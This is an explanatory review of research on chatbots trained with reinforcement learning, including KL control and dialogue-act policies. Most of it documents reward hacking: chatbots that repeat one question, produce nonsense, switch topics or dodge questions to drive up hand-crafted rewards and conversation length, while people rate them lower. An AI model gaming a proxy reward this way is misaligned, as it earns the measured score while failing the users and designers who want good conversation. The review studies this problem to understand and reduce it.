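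The questions follow directly from the reward, since a question word and a question mark earn the full score for questions whether or not the sentence makes sense. Jaques and colleagues describe the length as part of the same exploit, but it is harder to explain because none of the seven parts rewards the chatbot for the number of words in its own replies. The chatbot could have learned that long replies draw long answers, or it could have failed to learn when to stop.

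The broken English probably comes from Q-learning itself. The chatbot learned from a fixed set of recorded chats, so it could not try a new reply and see how a user reacted. Suppose all 20,000 words in its vocabulary are equally good choices, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.4 too high. With eight possible actions, as in some video games, it would be only about 0.14 too high. A chatbot that could still practise on people would try the overrated word, get a poor response and lower its estimate. Batch Q could not correct the error, and each estimate also fed into the estimates for earlier words.

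Batch Q exploited the question reward and also learned badly from a fixed dataset, two faults that are easy to confuse. The reward explains why Batch Q asked questions. It didn't penalize nonsensical ones, but that doesn't explain why Batch Q produced them.

### KL control

Jaques and colleagues dealt with both faults by penalising the policy for moving away from the prior. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy then maximizes

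E_q[r(τ)] / c − KL[q(τ) ‖ p(τ)],

where

- τ is a sequence of words that the chatbot might produce;
- q(τ) is the probability of that sequence under the policy, and p(τ) its probability under the prior;
- r(τ) is the reward for the sequence, and E_q is the average over sequences drawn from the policy;
- c controls the balance, and a larger c makes the reward count for less (Jaques and colleagues set it to 2);
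- KL[q ‖ p] is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over sequences drawn from the policy, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The objective splits into a score for each word,

r / c + log p(word | context) − log π(word | context),

where π is the policy's probability for the word. The middle term is strongly negative for a word that the prior considers very unlikely, so implausible sentences become expensive. The last term is larger when the policy spreads its probability over several words, which discourages it from always saying the same thing.

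As a simplified example, suppose the chatbot makes a single choice between a reply with a question, which earns a reward of 1, and a reply without one, which earns 0. The prior gives the reply with a question a probability of 30%, and c is 2.

| Policy | Chance of a question | Reward / c | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prior | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Best under KL control | 0.41 | 0.207 | 0.029 | 0.178 |
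| Always asks | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.204 | −0.704 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to always ask a question. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the prior's probability for each reply by e^(r/c), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. For questions, this factor is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, so they become somewhat more common. A garbled question earns the same reward as a sensible one, but if the prior gives it a probability of one in a billion, the best policy gives it less than two in a billion.

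KL control doesn't change the reward, so a chatbot can still exploit it with ordinary English. Jaques and colleagues found that their KL-control chatbots became more polite, cheerful and supportive, presumably because people had responded pleasantly to such language in the recorded chats. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks what's up, and the chatbot says it is happy that the user is not alone. The reply makes little sense as an answer, but the user thanks the chatbot warmly.

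Developers now often use the same kind of penalty when they train large language models on rewards learned from human feedback, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without any penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time on the kind of prompt used in training. A strong KL penalty suppressed this, but mostly because the model hardly changed. Its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so it missed most of what reinforcement learning would have taught it.

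### Higher rewards, lower ratings

In the 2019 test, crowdworkers rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. Batch Q scored 11.91, and the three KL-control versions scored between 13.98 and 14.67. Together, the KL-control versions did significantly better than the others, but all three scored well below the midpoint of 20.

The printed total for Batch Q seems to be wrong. Its five average ratings add up to 10.92, while those of every other chatbot in the table add up to within 0.02 of the printed total. If the averages are right, KL control helped by about one point more than the printed totals imply.

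Jaques and colleagues reported in a footnote to their 2019 results that the trained chatbots earned a higher reward from users' reactions than the prior did, but not higher quality ratings. They thought the rewards did not fully capture what makes a conversation good. They did not give the prior's ratings.

They did print them a year later, in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). That study repeated the experiment with 45,179 pairs of messages and replies. It also revised the reward to keep only measures that were higher for replies users had upvoted, which excluded conversation length. Eighty crowdworkers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each chatbot.

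| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | Reward from users' reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | not printed | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q with cautious estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning restricted to words sampled from the prior | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL control | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL control with a softer maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

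The cautious version takes the lowest of several estimates for each word, and the softer maximum averages over possible next words instead of using only the highest estimate. The 2019 test also included a KL-control version that averaged several priors, which scored 14.44. The rewards in the last column are standardised, so 0 is the average.

In the 2020 figures, both KL-control chatbots drew more of the reactions that the reward measured than the prior did, but people rated them about four points lower. The one with the highest reward, 0.25, was rated lower than the other KL-control chatbot. The prior's 95% confidence interval does not overlap with that of either KL-control chatbot, so the drop in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance.

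The largest difference was in diversity, where the prior scored 4.05 and the KL-control versions scored 2.65 and 2.30. All the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the prior. The researchers suspected that, with so little data, training had narrowed the chatbots to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. They also trained eight chatbots on one reward each. The best of these had learned to avoid repetition and scored 15.48, slightly below the prior.

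### Is a trailing question an exploit?

Under two similar definitions, whether the questions in the 2016 replies count as exploitation depends on what the designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

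Li and colleagues wanted replies that were easy to answer, and they presented the trained chatbot's questions as an improvement. Judges also found its replies easier to answer. On this view, the chatbot did what its designers asked for, so asking questions was not an exploit, even though it was also the easiest way to earn r1.

People in live chats also preferred chatbots that asked more questions than people usually do. See and colleagues trained a chatbot that let them set the share of replies containing a question, and had crowdworkers chat with each version for six turns. The version they rated most engaging asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, compared with 28.8% for people in the training conversations. The version they rated the best listener did so in 48.9%. When a version asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, only 11.9% of its partners said it asked too many. Both speakers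 were told to get to know each other, which helps explain this tolerance, and See and colleagues warn that constant questions may be less welcome in real life.

People who had no such instructions provide weaker support. *Let's Get Personal* (2023) reports tests on users of a chatbot in the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems. Most users could get personal questions, either a choice between two options or an open-ended hypothetical, and the rest got none. Conversations with these questions were longer, and users gave on-topic answers to about 88% of 5,113 questions. But the difference in length became statistically significant only when the researchers counted conversations with at least one such question. Users who leave early may never reach one, so this rule alone could favour longer conversations.

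The strongest contrary evidence comes from ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition that used the same getting-to-know-you task as See and colleagues. According to *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), Hugging Face's chatbot had the best automatic scores, but people enjoyed talking to it less than to the winner (2.68 against 3.11 out of 4). The organisers reread a sample of conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and often complained that this chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it opened a reply with a question word 107 times, while people did so 12 times. The organisers suggested this might explain its lower score.

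The two results are less opposed than they seem, because they are based on different ways of counting questions. See and colleagues counted any reply with a question mark, including replies that answer the partner before asking something. The organisers counted replies that begin with a question word, which are more likely to ignore what the partner just said. They add that questions make a conversation feel disjointed, especially when unrelated to what came before.

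The method used to make a chatbot ask more questions also matters. See and colleagues tried raising the scores of question words and the question mark while the chatbot was choosing its words, but this could produce replies such as "What???????", much like Batch Q's. Their preferred method trained the chatbot on human replies sorted by whether they contained a question, so its questions still resembled human ones. In the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues trained one KL-control chatbot on the question reward alone. Its total rating of 14.71 was higher than the ratings for six of the seven other single rewards, including laughter and the users' own votes. Batch Q, whose reward included the same formula, produced nonsense.

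*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives a stricter definition that doesn't depend on intention. Reward hacking is optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true reward and getting poor results on the true one. The paper also proves that, if the policy may be any random mixture of behaviours, a substitute can be completely safe only if it or the true reward is constant. Every useful conversational reward is therefore exploitable in principle, and the practical question is whether training finds an exploit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes testing this by checking whether the trained policy does worse on the true reward than a base policy did.

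If we use people's ratings as the true reward, the 2020 chatbots fail this test, including those with KL control. The 2016 chatbot passes it against the mutual information model, but only according to judges who never talked to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an exploit can raise the computed reward without changing the quality of the work, so comparing ratings would not reveal it.

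The 2016 chatbot's questions are best judged one at a time. "I'm 16, why are you asking?" is the kind of reply r1 was meant to encourage, because it answers the message and gives the partner something to say. Replying "What's yours?" to a question about the chatbot's name is a mild exploit, because it prompts the partner to speak again without answering. In the name-and-age cycle, the agents answer each question, and the exploit is asking it again.

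## Did other researchers get the method to work?

Two teams rebuilt the 2016 chatbot to compare it with their own systems. In one rebuild, judges rated its replies above those of a plain seq2seq model, but in the other, reinforcement learning made a stronger network worse. Both teams got better results when reinforcement learning chose only what kind of thing to say next and left the wording to a network that was no longer being trained.

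### A rebuild on Chinese forum posts

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, collected 30 million two-person conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum similar to Reddit, and trained their chatbots on 9 million of them. To rebuild the 2016 system, they finished a program that the GitHub user liuyuemaicha had published as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation in tensorflow*. Its README describes the program as about 80% complete and lists a seq2seq model with mutual information among the unwritten parts. This gap could be important because the 2016 chatbot trained on mutual information before it talked to a simulated partner. Xu and colleagues don't say how they filled it.

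They did print all eight of their dull responses, which they picked by frequency in the forum data: "I do not know", "I do not know either", "You are right", "I think you are right", "I think so", "OK", "I see" and "Are you a man or a woman?". Because several of these express agreement, the ease-of-answering reward (r1) penalises any remark that people are likely to agree with.

Three native speakers rated each chatbot's replies to 1,000 test conversations. They gave a 2 to replies that were relevant, natural and interesting, a 1 to those that were usable but perhaps uninformative, and a 0 to those that were irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical. The average in the table is calculated from the shares of each rating.

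| Chatbot | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Average | Turns, bot to bot | Turns, live with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 | – | – |
| Hierarchical seq2seq | 44.7% | 45.6% | 9.7% | 0.65 | – | – |
| Hierarchical seq2seq with a random variable | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% | 0.83 | – | – |
| Rebuilt 2016 chatbot | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 0.75 | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Dialogue-act model, supervised only | 27.9% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 0.96 | 7.36 | 5.24 |
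| Dialogue-act model with reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 38.6% | 27.3% | 0.93 | 7.87 | 5.58 |

The rebuilt chatbot earned the top rating about three times as often as the seq2seq model. It also had a higher BLEU score (5.57 against 4.67 for single words), the same order as in the 2016 footnote. But a hierarchical model with a random variable, which used no reinforcement learning, was rated higher than the rebuilt chatbot.

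The rebuild's average of 4.36 turns in conversations with itself is close to the 4.48 that Li and colleagues reported, but this is probably a coincidence. The 2016 test stopped a conversation at the first dull phrase and always before the eighth turn, while Xu and colleagues had no rule about dull phrases and allowed 20 turns. They also didn't measure how long the seq2seq model's conversations lasted, so they didn't repeat the 2016 comparison of lengths.

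Their live test is more valuable because the 2016 paper had none. Five native speakers each had 100 conversations with each of three chatbots without knowing which was which. The chatbot opened with a line from the test data, and a conversation ended when the tester thought it couldn't continue or when the chatbot repeated itself. The rebuilt chatbot's conversations averaged 4.54 turns, the shortest of the three. The test again included no seq2seq model, so it can't show whether the 2016 rewards made live conversations longer or shorter.

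A rebuilt baseline is good evidence of how well a recipe works when another team follows it. This one suggests that the recipe improves single replies in a second language and a different kind of text. It is weak evidence about the original chatbot, which learned from English film subtitles with different dull phrases and a complete program. The team also had more reason to tune its own model than the baseline. In one printed conversation, the rebuilt chatbot says "I come from Shanghai too" and gets the same sentence back. In another, a speaker asks twice whether Singapore has interesting places, which the information-flow reward (r2) should have discouraged. Either that reward was too weak or the rebuilt chatbot hadn't learned much from it.

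### A rebuild that made the chatbot worse

Bao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Know More about Each Other*, rebuilt the 2016 method on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each person plays a character described in a short profile. They replaced the original's plain seq2seq starting model with a better one, KG-Net, which works facts from the profile into its replies.

The training lowered every automatic score that *Know More about Each Other* reports for the two systems. KG-Net produced 21 different words per 1,000 generated, and the rebuilt chatbot produced 12. The F1 score for how well the replies used the profiles (1 is perfect) fell from 0.169 to 0.094. In a printed sample, one agent says "i am a chef" twice in one turn and repeats the word "chef" a dozen times in its next.

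Bao and colleagues suspect that this happened because reinforcement learning changed the whole network, including the decoder, which writes the words. The coherence reward (r3) may also have contributed. Once a network has written "chef" five times, it may well assign a high probability to a sixth, so a long run of the same word could raise the average that r3 rewards. Nobody tested this explanation, and KG-Net's own sample conversation also repeats itself, though in complete sentences.

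*Improving a Sequence-to-Sequence NLP Model Using a Reinforcement Learning Policy Algorithm* (Jabri, Aboulbichr and El ouaazizi, 2022) adds little independent evidence for the 2016 results. It uses the same formulas and weights and reports average conversation lengths of 2.76, 3.54 and 4.63 turns for the three systems, each within 0.15 turns of the original. But 17 of its 18 sample replies match those in the 2016 paper apart from punctuation and capitals, and separately trained networks are unlikely to produce the same sentences.

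### Choosing the kind of reply

Researchers working on negotiation had already tried to separate strategy from wording. After Lewis and colleagues saw their bargaining agents drift away from human language, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017) proposed a network that first picks a plan for its next message and then writes the message. Reinforcement learning changes only the part that picks the plan. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) reports that agents trained on broad dialogue acts negotiated better and used more varied language than agents trained on words, even without reinforcement learning.

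Xu and colleagues applied the idea to chit-chat. They defined seven dialogue acts, which are labels for what a turn does, such as asking a question. Three native speakers labeled 500 conversations, and a classifier trained on these labels tagged the rest. The last column below gives the share of words in the model's replies that did not appear in the preceding conversation.

| Act | Share of human turns | New words in the model's replies |
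|---|---|---|
| Stay on topic with a statement | 55.8% | 9.1% |
| Stay on topic with a question | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Stay on topic with an answer | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Switch topic with a statement | 12.4% | 16.8% |
| Switch topic with a question | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Answer and switch topic | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| Other, such as greetings and thanks | 1.1% | – |

The emphasis on switching came from the labelled conversations. Conversations with at least one change of topic lasted 8.4 turns on average, and the others lasted 7. Xu and colleagues concluded that people switch topic to keep a conversation going. The numbers don't establish this, because a longer conversation has more turns in which to switch.

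Their model has two networks. The policy network reads the whole conversation and picks one of the seven dialogue acts. The generation network then reads the last two turns, with the act attached as a special word, and writes the reply. Both networks first learn by imitation. The generation network is frozen during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot can still learn to pick the wrong act, but it can't learn a new way of writing replies.

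The frozen generator also shrinks the problem. The policy now has seven possible actions instead of infinitely many, so the program can estimate the value of each. It starts from the conversation so far, plays out ten continuations after a given act, and averages the results in the reward

reward = 0.67 × expected length + 0.33 × expected relevance.

Length is the number of turns in the simulated conversation. Relevance comes from a separate network that scores how well each reply fits what came before it, averaged over the conversation. A simulated conversation ends when

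- three turns in a row mean nearly the same thing, which the program infers when the encoder vectors of each neighbouring pair have a cosine above 0.9;
- a speaker nearly repeats their own previous turn, by the same test;
- or it reaches 20 turns.

The baseline for each turn is the average reward over the seven acts. The update credits each act only with the rewards from that turn on, which avoids the 2016 practice of crediting a reply with rewards earned before it.

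The reward weights length at 0.67 and relevance at 0.33, but the two are on different scales. Length can reach 20. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, as such scores usually do, half an extra turn adds as much reward as going from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. For example, if staying on topic leads to 7 turns with a relevance of 0.9, it earns 0.67 × 7 + 0.33 × 0.9 = 4.99. If switching topics leads to 8 turns with a relevance of 0.3, it earns 0.67 × 8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 5.46.

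### What reinforcement learning added

Most of the improvement over the rebuilt chatbot came from the dialogue acts. Conversations with the supervised version lasted 3.0 turns longer than with the rebuild in simulation and 0.7 turns longer with people. Reinforcement learning added another 0.5 turns in simulation and 0.3 with people. The simulated test used the same stopping rules as the reward, so the simulated gain shows how well training improved what it was optimizing. The gain with people is a better estimate of the real benefit, but it rests on five testers, and Xu and colleagues report significance tests only against the rebuilt chatbot.

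The ratings of single replies got no better on average. Reinforcement learning raised the share of good replies (rated 2) from 24.4% to 27.3%, but it also raised the share of bad replies (rated 0) from 27.9% to 34.1%. Each share comes from 3,000 judgements. The rise in bad replies is the more certain of the two. If the two sets of ratings are treated as separate samples, it is about 5 standard errors, or 3 if the three judges always agreed, compared with 2.6 or 1.5 for the rise in good replies.

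Xu and colleagues explain this by topic switching, and their figures support them:

| Simulated conversations | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one topic switch | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Average turns, with a switch | 8.66 | 8.18 |
| Average turns, without a switch | 4.78 | 2.67 |

Conversations became shorter within each group, and the overall average rose only because nearly all conversations now contained a topic switch. If the trained chatbot had kept its new lengths in each group but switched topic in 65.4% of conversations, it would have averaged 6.3 turns, about one fewer than before training. Some of this pattern is due to selection, since a conversation that ends after two or three turns has little chance to change topic.

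Of the labelled human conversations, 78.2% contained a topic switch, a smaller share than in the trained chatbot's conversations. The stopping rules help to explain why switching was rewarded. A conversation ends early only if turns resemble each other, and replies that switch topic bring in more new words. The policy could therefore prolong a conversation by changing the subject, whether or not the new subject made sense. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the training promotes switching "even with sacrifice on relevance of the current turn". The 2016 reward allowed the same trade-off between r2 and r3, but through the choice of words rather than dialogue acts.

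With training, the share of simulated conversations in which the chatbot asked a question fell from 36.5% to 32.4%. Unlike r1, this reward does not favour questions.

### Choosing attributes to avoid dull responses

Sankar and Ravi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, kept the 2016 reward for ease of answering but changed what the policy controls. Their policy picks attributes for the next reply, and the network writes a reply to match. The attributes were the ten most frequent dialogue acts from each of two labelled collections, one of telephone conversations and one of travel bookings.

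Their version of r1 fixes one weakness of the original formula by using the whole conversation to estimate how likely a dull response is. A reply like "Why?" can therefore score well in one conversation and badly in another. The text describes the reward as a negative log-likelihood, but the printed formula lacks the minus sign, so taken literally it rewards replies that lead to dull ones. The reward also covers only the next turn and doesn't use the simulated conversations from the 2016 work.

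Sankar and Ravi froze less of the network than Xu and colleagues did. Their policy includes the encoders, which the reply writer also depends on. To limit damage to the reply writer, they added a penalty for moving the network's weights away from their values after supervised training. This is similar to KL control but cruder, since KL control limits changes in the word probabilities. They do not mention a separate fixed model for computing r1, like the one that kept the 2016 policy from inflating its own score.

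Three judges compared replies to 200 messages from film subtitles:

| Comparison | Judged on | Won | Lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes against plain seq2seq | Diversity | 42.0% | 24.2% | 33.8% |
| Attributes against plain seq2seq | Relevance | 40.2% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning against attributes only | Diversity | 54.7% | 28.5% | 16.8% |
| Reinforcement learning against attributes only | Relevance | 43.3% | 26.6% | 30.1% |

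The 3.4-point lead on relevance in the first comparison could easily be due to chance. The gains from reinforcement learning are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation even if the judges always agreed (z = 2.8 for relevance and 4.1 for diversity). Unlike Xu and colleagues, Sankar and Ravi found that the training made replies more relevant, perhaps because their reward had no term for length. Their network was also poor before reinforcement learning, answering a complaint about cake with "i dont think i dont think anything".

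Sankar and Ravi also counted eight stock phrases before and after the training. "I don't understand why" fell from 15.6% of replies to zero, and "I don't know how" from 14.0% to zero. Phrases they say were not on their list of dull responses fell too, such as "I would love to see", from 5.7% to 0.7%. This is the best support for the 2016 assumption that avoiding the listed phrases also discourages other dull ones. But "thank you so much" rose slightly, to 7.6%, and "I have no idea", one of the two phrases that Li and colleagues print from their own list, rose from 3.3% to 4.3%.

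Some of the replacements are almost as dull. The trained chatbot answers the complaint about cake with "i cant wait to see you in the city", and another message with "i was just thinking about the same thing", which could follow almost anything. Neither remark is likely to prompt an "I have no idea", so r1 would do little to discourage them. Sankar and Ravi also hoped that the policy would learn to keep people engaged by answering "how old are you?" with "why do you ask?" instead of an age. The 2016 chatbot's "What's yours?" evaded the question in the same way.

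### Choosing which fact to mention

Bao and colleagues narrowed the choice in another way. Their policy picks one sentence from the speaker's profile, such as "i like to ski", and a frozen decoder turns it into a reply. The reward for a conversation is the sum of two parts. A neural network scores each reply for coherence with the conversation and the profiles, and these scores are added up. The second part is informativeness, which is

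(share of profile facts mentioned by the end) − (sum, over all turns, of the share of facts mentioned again).

Suppose the two profiles contain five facts. One agent mentions the first fact, its partner mentions the fourth, and the first agent then repeats the first. The conversation has covered two of the five facts and repeated one, so it scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the third turn had mentioned a new fact, the score would have been 0.6.

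This formula would not reward the name-and-age cycle seen in 2016, because it takes into account everything the speakers have mentioned. Asking Daniel's age again would add nothing new, and repeating an answer would lower the score. The stopping rules in Xu and colleagues' reward, however, compare only neighbouring turns and a speaker's last two, so the same cycle could run for all 20 turns and earn the highest possible score for length.

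Three judges compared each of 100 pairs of simulated eight-turn conversations, and the majority decided. They preferred the new chatbot to KG-Net by 65 to 17 and to the rebuilt 2016 chatbot by 79 to 12, with the rest tied. It is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because Bao and colleagues report no version of their chatbot that chose facts by imitation alone. Their reward had a correlation of 0.62 with the judges' overall scores, against 0.52 for the best other automatic measure. But they computed this correlation on the comparison with KG-Net, after training their chatbot to raise the reward. The reward would therefore correlate with the judges' preference for that chatbot even if it couldn't distinguish better from worse conversations by the same system.

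Because the program detects facts by matching keywords, an agent could still earn the informativeness score by reciting its profile without responding to the other speaker. In the printed sample, one speaker says it is studying to be a lawyer, the other replies "interesting. i love to read crime novels", and the first says it loves to go camping. The conversation moves forward mostly because each speaker keeps stating facts about itself. Judges still rated this chatbot more coherent than KG-Net, by 52 to 15.

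### Did narrower choices stop the gaming?

Limiting the policy's choices largely prevented broken language, but the policy could still exploit the reward. A policy that picks among seven acts instead of picking words can at worst overuse one of them. If Xu and colleagues' chatbot had switched topic with a question at every turn, it would have used that act about 21 times as often as people do, but a network trained only on human conversation would still have generated each reply.

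But the frozen network still had its old faults. Xu and colleagues print two live chats with the version trained with reinforcement learning, and in both, the program ended the conversation when the chatbot was about to repeat a question the tester had just answered. The policy could choose a different dialogue act but couldn't correct the wording.

The policy then exploited whatever it still controlled. With a reward for length, it exploited the choice of topic, and bad replies became more common. With r1 alone, it replaced some stock phrases with others that were not on the list. Bao and colleagues' results show the least sign of gaming, and only their reward, of the three, kept track of what the speakers had already mentioned. The comparison is suggestive at best, because none of the teams tested another team's reward on its own chatbot, and Bao and colleagues never tested theirs with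 live users.

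## How did people rate chatbots trained on later hand-crafted rewards?

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) also wanted training to act on something larger than single words. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, the policy chose a vector of numbers that represented the whole reply, rather than an option from a short list. Training could also change the network that turned the vector into words. They tried five hand-crafted rewards, first one at a time and then together, and people chatted live with every resulting chatbot.

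### Five rewards

All the chatbots started from a network that had learned to imitate 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual talk. The program then computed these rewards:

| Reward | What the program measured | Weight when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | How cheerful the chatbot's reply is, according to an emoji-predicting network like the one Jaques and colleagues used | 0.15 |
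| Questions | Whether the reply contains both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 |
| Low repetition | A penalty for reusing words from the chatbot's earlier turns, apart from question words and stop words (very common words such as "the") | 0.50 |
| Similarity | The cosine between a vector for the partner's message and a vector for the reply | 0.05 |
| Low toxicity | A penalty equal to the probability that the reply is toxic, according to a classifier trained on 160,000 online comments | 0.05 |

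Saleh and colleagues standardised each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then added the rewards up. Their weights therefore show roughly how much each reward counted, unlike the 2016 weights.

The question rule is stricter than the one Jaques and colleagues used, which gave half the reward for a question word or a question mark alone, but "What?" still earns the full reward. The repetition penalty covers all the chatbot's earlier turns, so it would penalize the name-and-age cycle of 2016. But a chatbot could probably ask "What do you do?" every turn without penalty, because the sentence consists of a question word and words on most stop-word lists.

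Only the similarity reward uses the partner's message. The other four, which carry 95% of the combined weight, depend entirely on what the chatbot said. A chatbot that asked a new, cheerful and polite question every turn and ignored the answers would score well on those four.

### Rewarding words or rewarding a whole reply

Each training conversation began with a line from the Reddit data. The chatbot and a fixed copy of itself then took three turns each, for seven messages in all. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and drift off topic.

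They compared two ways of using the reward. The first was word-level REINFORCE, much as in 2016, except that each reply got credit only for rewards that came after it was chosen. Each update raises or lowers the probability of every word in the reply. This involves a very large number of small choices from a 20,000-word vocabulary, and a reward such as low repetition can't be credited to any one of them.

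The second method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (VHRL), relies on the structure of the starting network, which is called VHRED. One part of VHRED reads the words of a message, and another keeps track of the conversation and updates once per message. From the conversation so far, the network computes a normal distribution and draws a vector z of 600 numbers from it. The decoder then writes the reply from z and the conversation. VHRL treats the choice of z as an action, alongside the choice of words, and minimises

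loss = −[α × R × log p(z | s) + β × R × log π(reply | z, s)],

where

- s is the conversation so far;
- R is the sum of the rewards from this reply onward, with later rewards counting for less;
- p(z | s) is the probability density of the vector that the network drew;
- π(reply | z, s) is the probability of the words, given that vector;
- α and β set how strongly the reward acts on each choice.

In a simplified example of how the first term works, z is a single number that the network draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network draws 0.5 and the reply earns a reward of 1, an update with α at 1 and a step size of 0.1 moves the mean to 0.05, so the network will draw numbers near 0.5 slightly more often. If the reward is −1, the mean moves to −0.05. Standardising the rewards means an average reply earns about 0, so the updates need no separate baseline.

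VHRL trains the choice of z and the choice of words together. When the decoder's update could no longer reach the part of the network that chooses z, ratings were much lower (a total of 12.24, against 14.49 for the full method). Xu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues froze the decoder to protect the language, but VHRL kept changing it, and people still found its English as fluent as before.

### Ratings for one reward at a time

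Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers for two tests. After chatting live with a chatbot for at least three turns, they rated its quality, fluency, diversity and relatedness (how much its replies depended on what the user had said), each from 1 to 7, so the total can range from 4 to 28. The first test covered ten chatbots, one for each pairing of a reward with a training method. The second column below shows which method raised the computed reward more during training.

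| Reward | Raised the reward more | Total rating, REINFORCE | Total rating, VHRL | Chat length, REINFORCE | Chat length, VHRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | REINFORCE | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |
| Low repetition | VHRL | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Low toxicity | Equal | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Positive sentiment | Equal | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Similarity | VHRL | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |

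The printed totals are unreliable. Each is 1.2 to 1.6 lower than the sum of its four ratings. For VHRL trained on questions, that sum is 15.48. Ranking by the sums instead would only swap the two sentiment chatbots.

The question reward led to both the highest quality rating in the study, 3.27 for VHRL, and the lowest diversity rating in either test, 2.45 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE quickly learned to ask one question over and over, which earned the reward every time. VHRL learned to ask more questions than the original chatbot but earned less of the reward than REINFORCE did. It was also becoming repetitive, though less so. In its printed samples it asks "what do you do for fun?" and soon afterwards "what do you like to do in your life?" Nobody trained VHRL for longer to see whether it would also settle on one question.

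With the similarity reward, VHRL earned more reward than REINFORCE, but this time it was the one people rated lower. Its replies scored 2.22 for relatedness, the quality the reward was supposed to improve, while those of REINFORCE scored 2.73. VHRL's score was the lowest of the ten chatbots. The method that earned more reward also got better ratings only when the reward was for low repetition.

Two of the rewards allowed replies that had little to do with the conversation. The VHRL chatbot trained on sentiment answers a greeting by saying it spends a lot of time in its sunroom and enjoys it. The one trained on low toxicity says almost the same thing to a user who has just called it an idiot. The toxicity reward did reduce swearing. Across 10,000 test messages, the original chatbot swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training cut that rate by more than two-thirds. But a classifier trained on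 abusive comments probably relies heavily on swear words, so the swearing rate measures nearly the same thing as the reward.

The first test compared the rewards with each other, but it didn't include the original VHRED chatbot, so it can't show whether any reward used alone was better than no reinforcement learning.

### Do longer chats mean better chats?

Raters could chat as long as they liked, so Saleh and colleagues treated chat length as a sign of engagement. The longest chats in either test, at 12.98, were with the chatbot that kept repeating its question and had the lowest total rating.

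Across the ten chatbots, chat length and total rating had a correlation of −0.56, almost entirely because of the chatbot that repeated a question. Without it, the correlation is about −0.1, so length gave almost no information about how much people liked the others. A plausible explanation for its long chats is that each question calls for an answer, so the user never reaches a natural place to stop.

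Saleh and colleagues cite *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), about a companion chatbot launched in 2014, for their use of chat length as a measure. XiaoIce's developers judged it by the average number of turns per session, but they averaged over millions of users and periods of one to six months. They chose such long periods because a bland but interactive reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation, but in the long run few people want to talk again to a chatbot that always answers like that. They also noted that useful skills often shorten conversations because users get what they came for. A single conversation with a crowdworker doesn't show whether that person would have come back.

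Studies of other chatbots have also found that longer sessions don't always mean more satisfied users. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo and found that the 10% with the longest sessions started fewer sessions than average. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) analysed a chatbot from the Alexa Prize and found that ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. The researchers suspected that users had exhausted the chatbot's limited material. Earlier work on all the chatbots in the competition had found that longer conversations got higher ratings. Length therefore works fairly well for comparing ordinary chatbots, but it fails when a chatbot prolongs the conversation for its own sake.

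Conversations that go badly can even be longer. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated the empathy of language models turn by turn, and conversations with at least one poorly rated turn lasted 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the rest. Part of this difference arises because a longer conversation has more turns that could be rated poorly.

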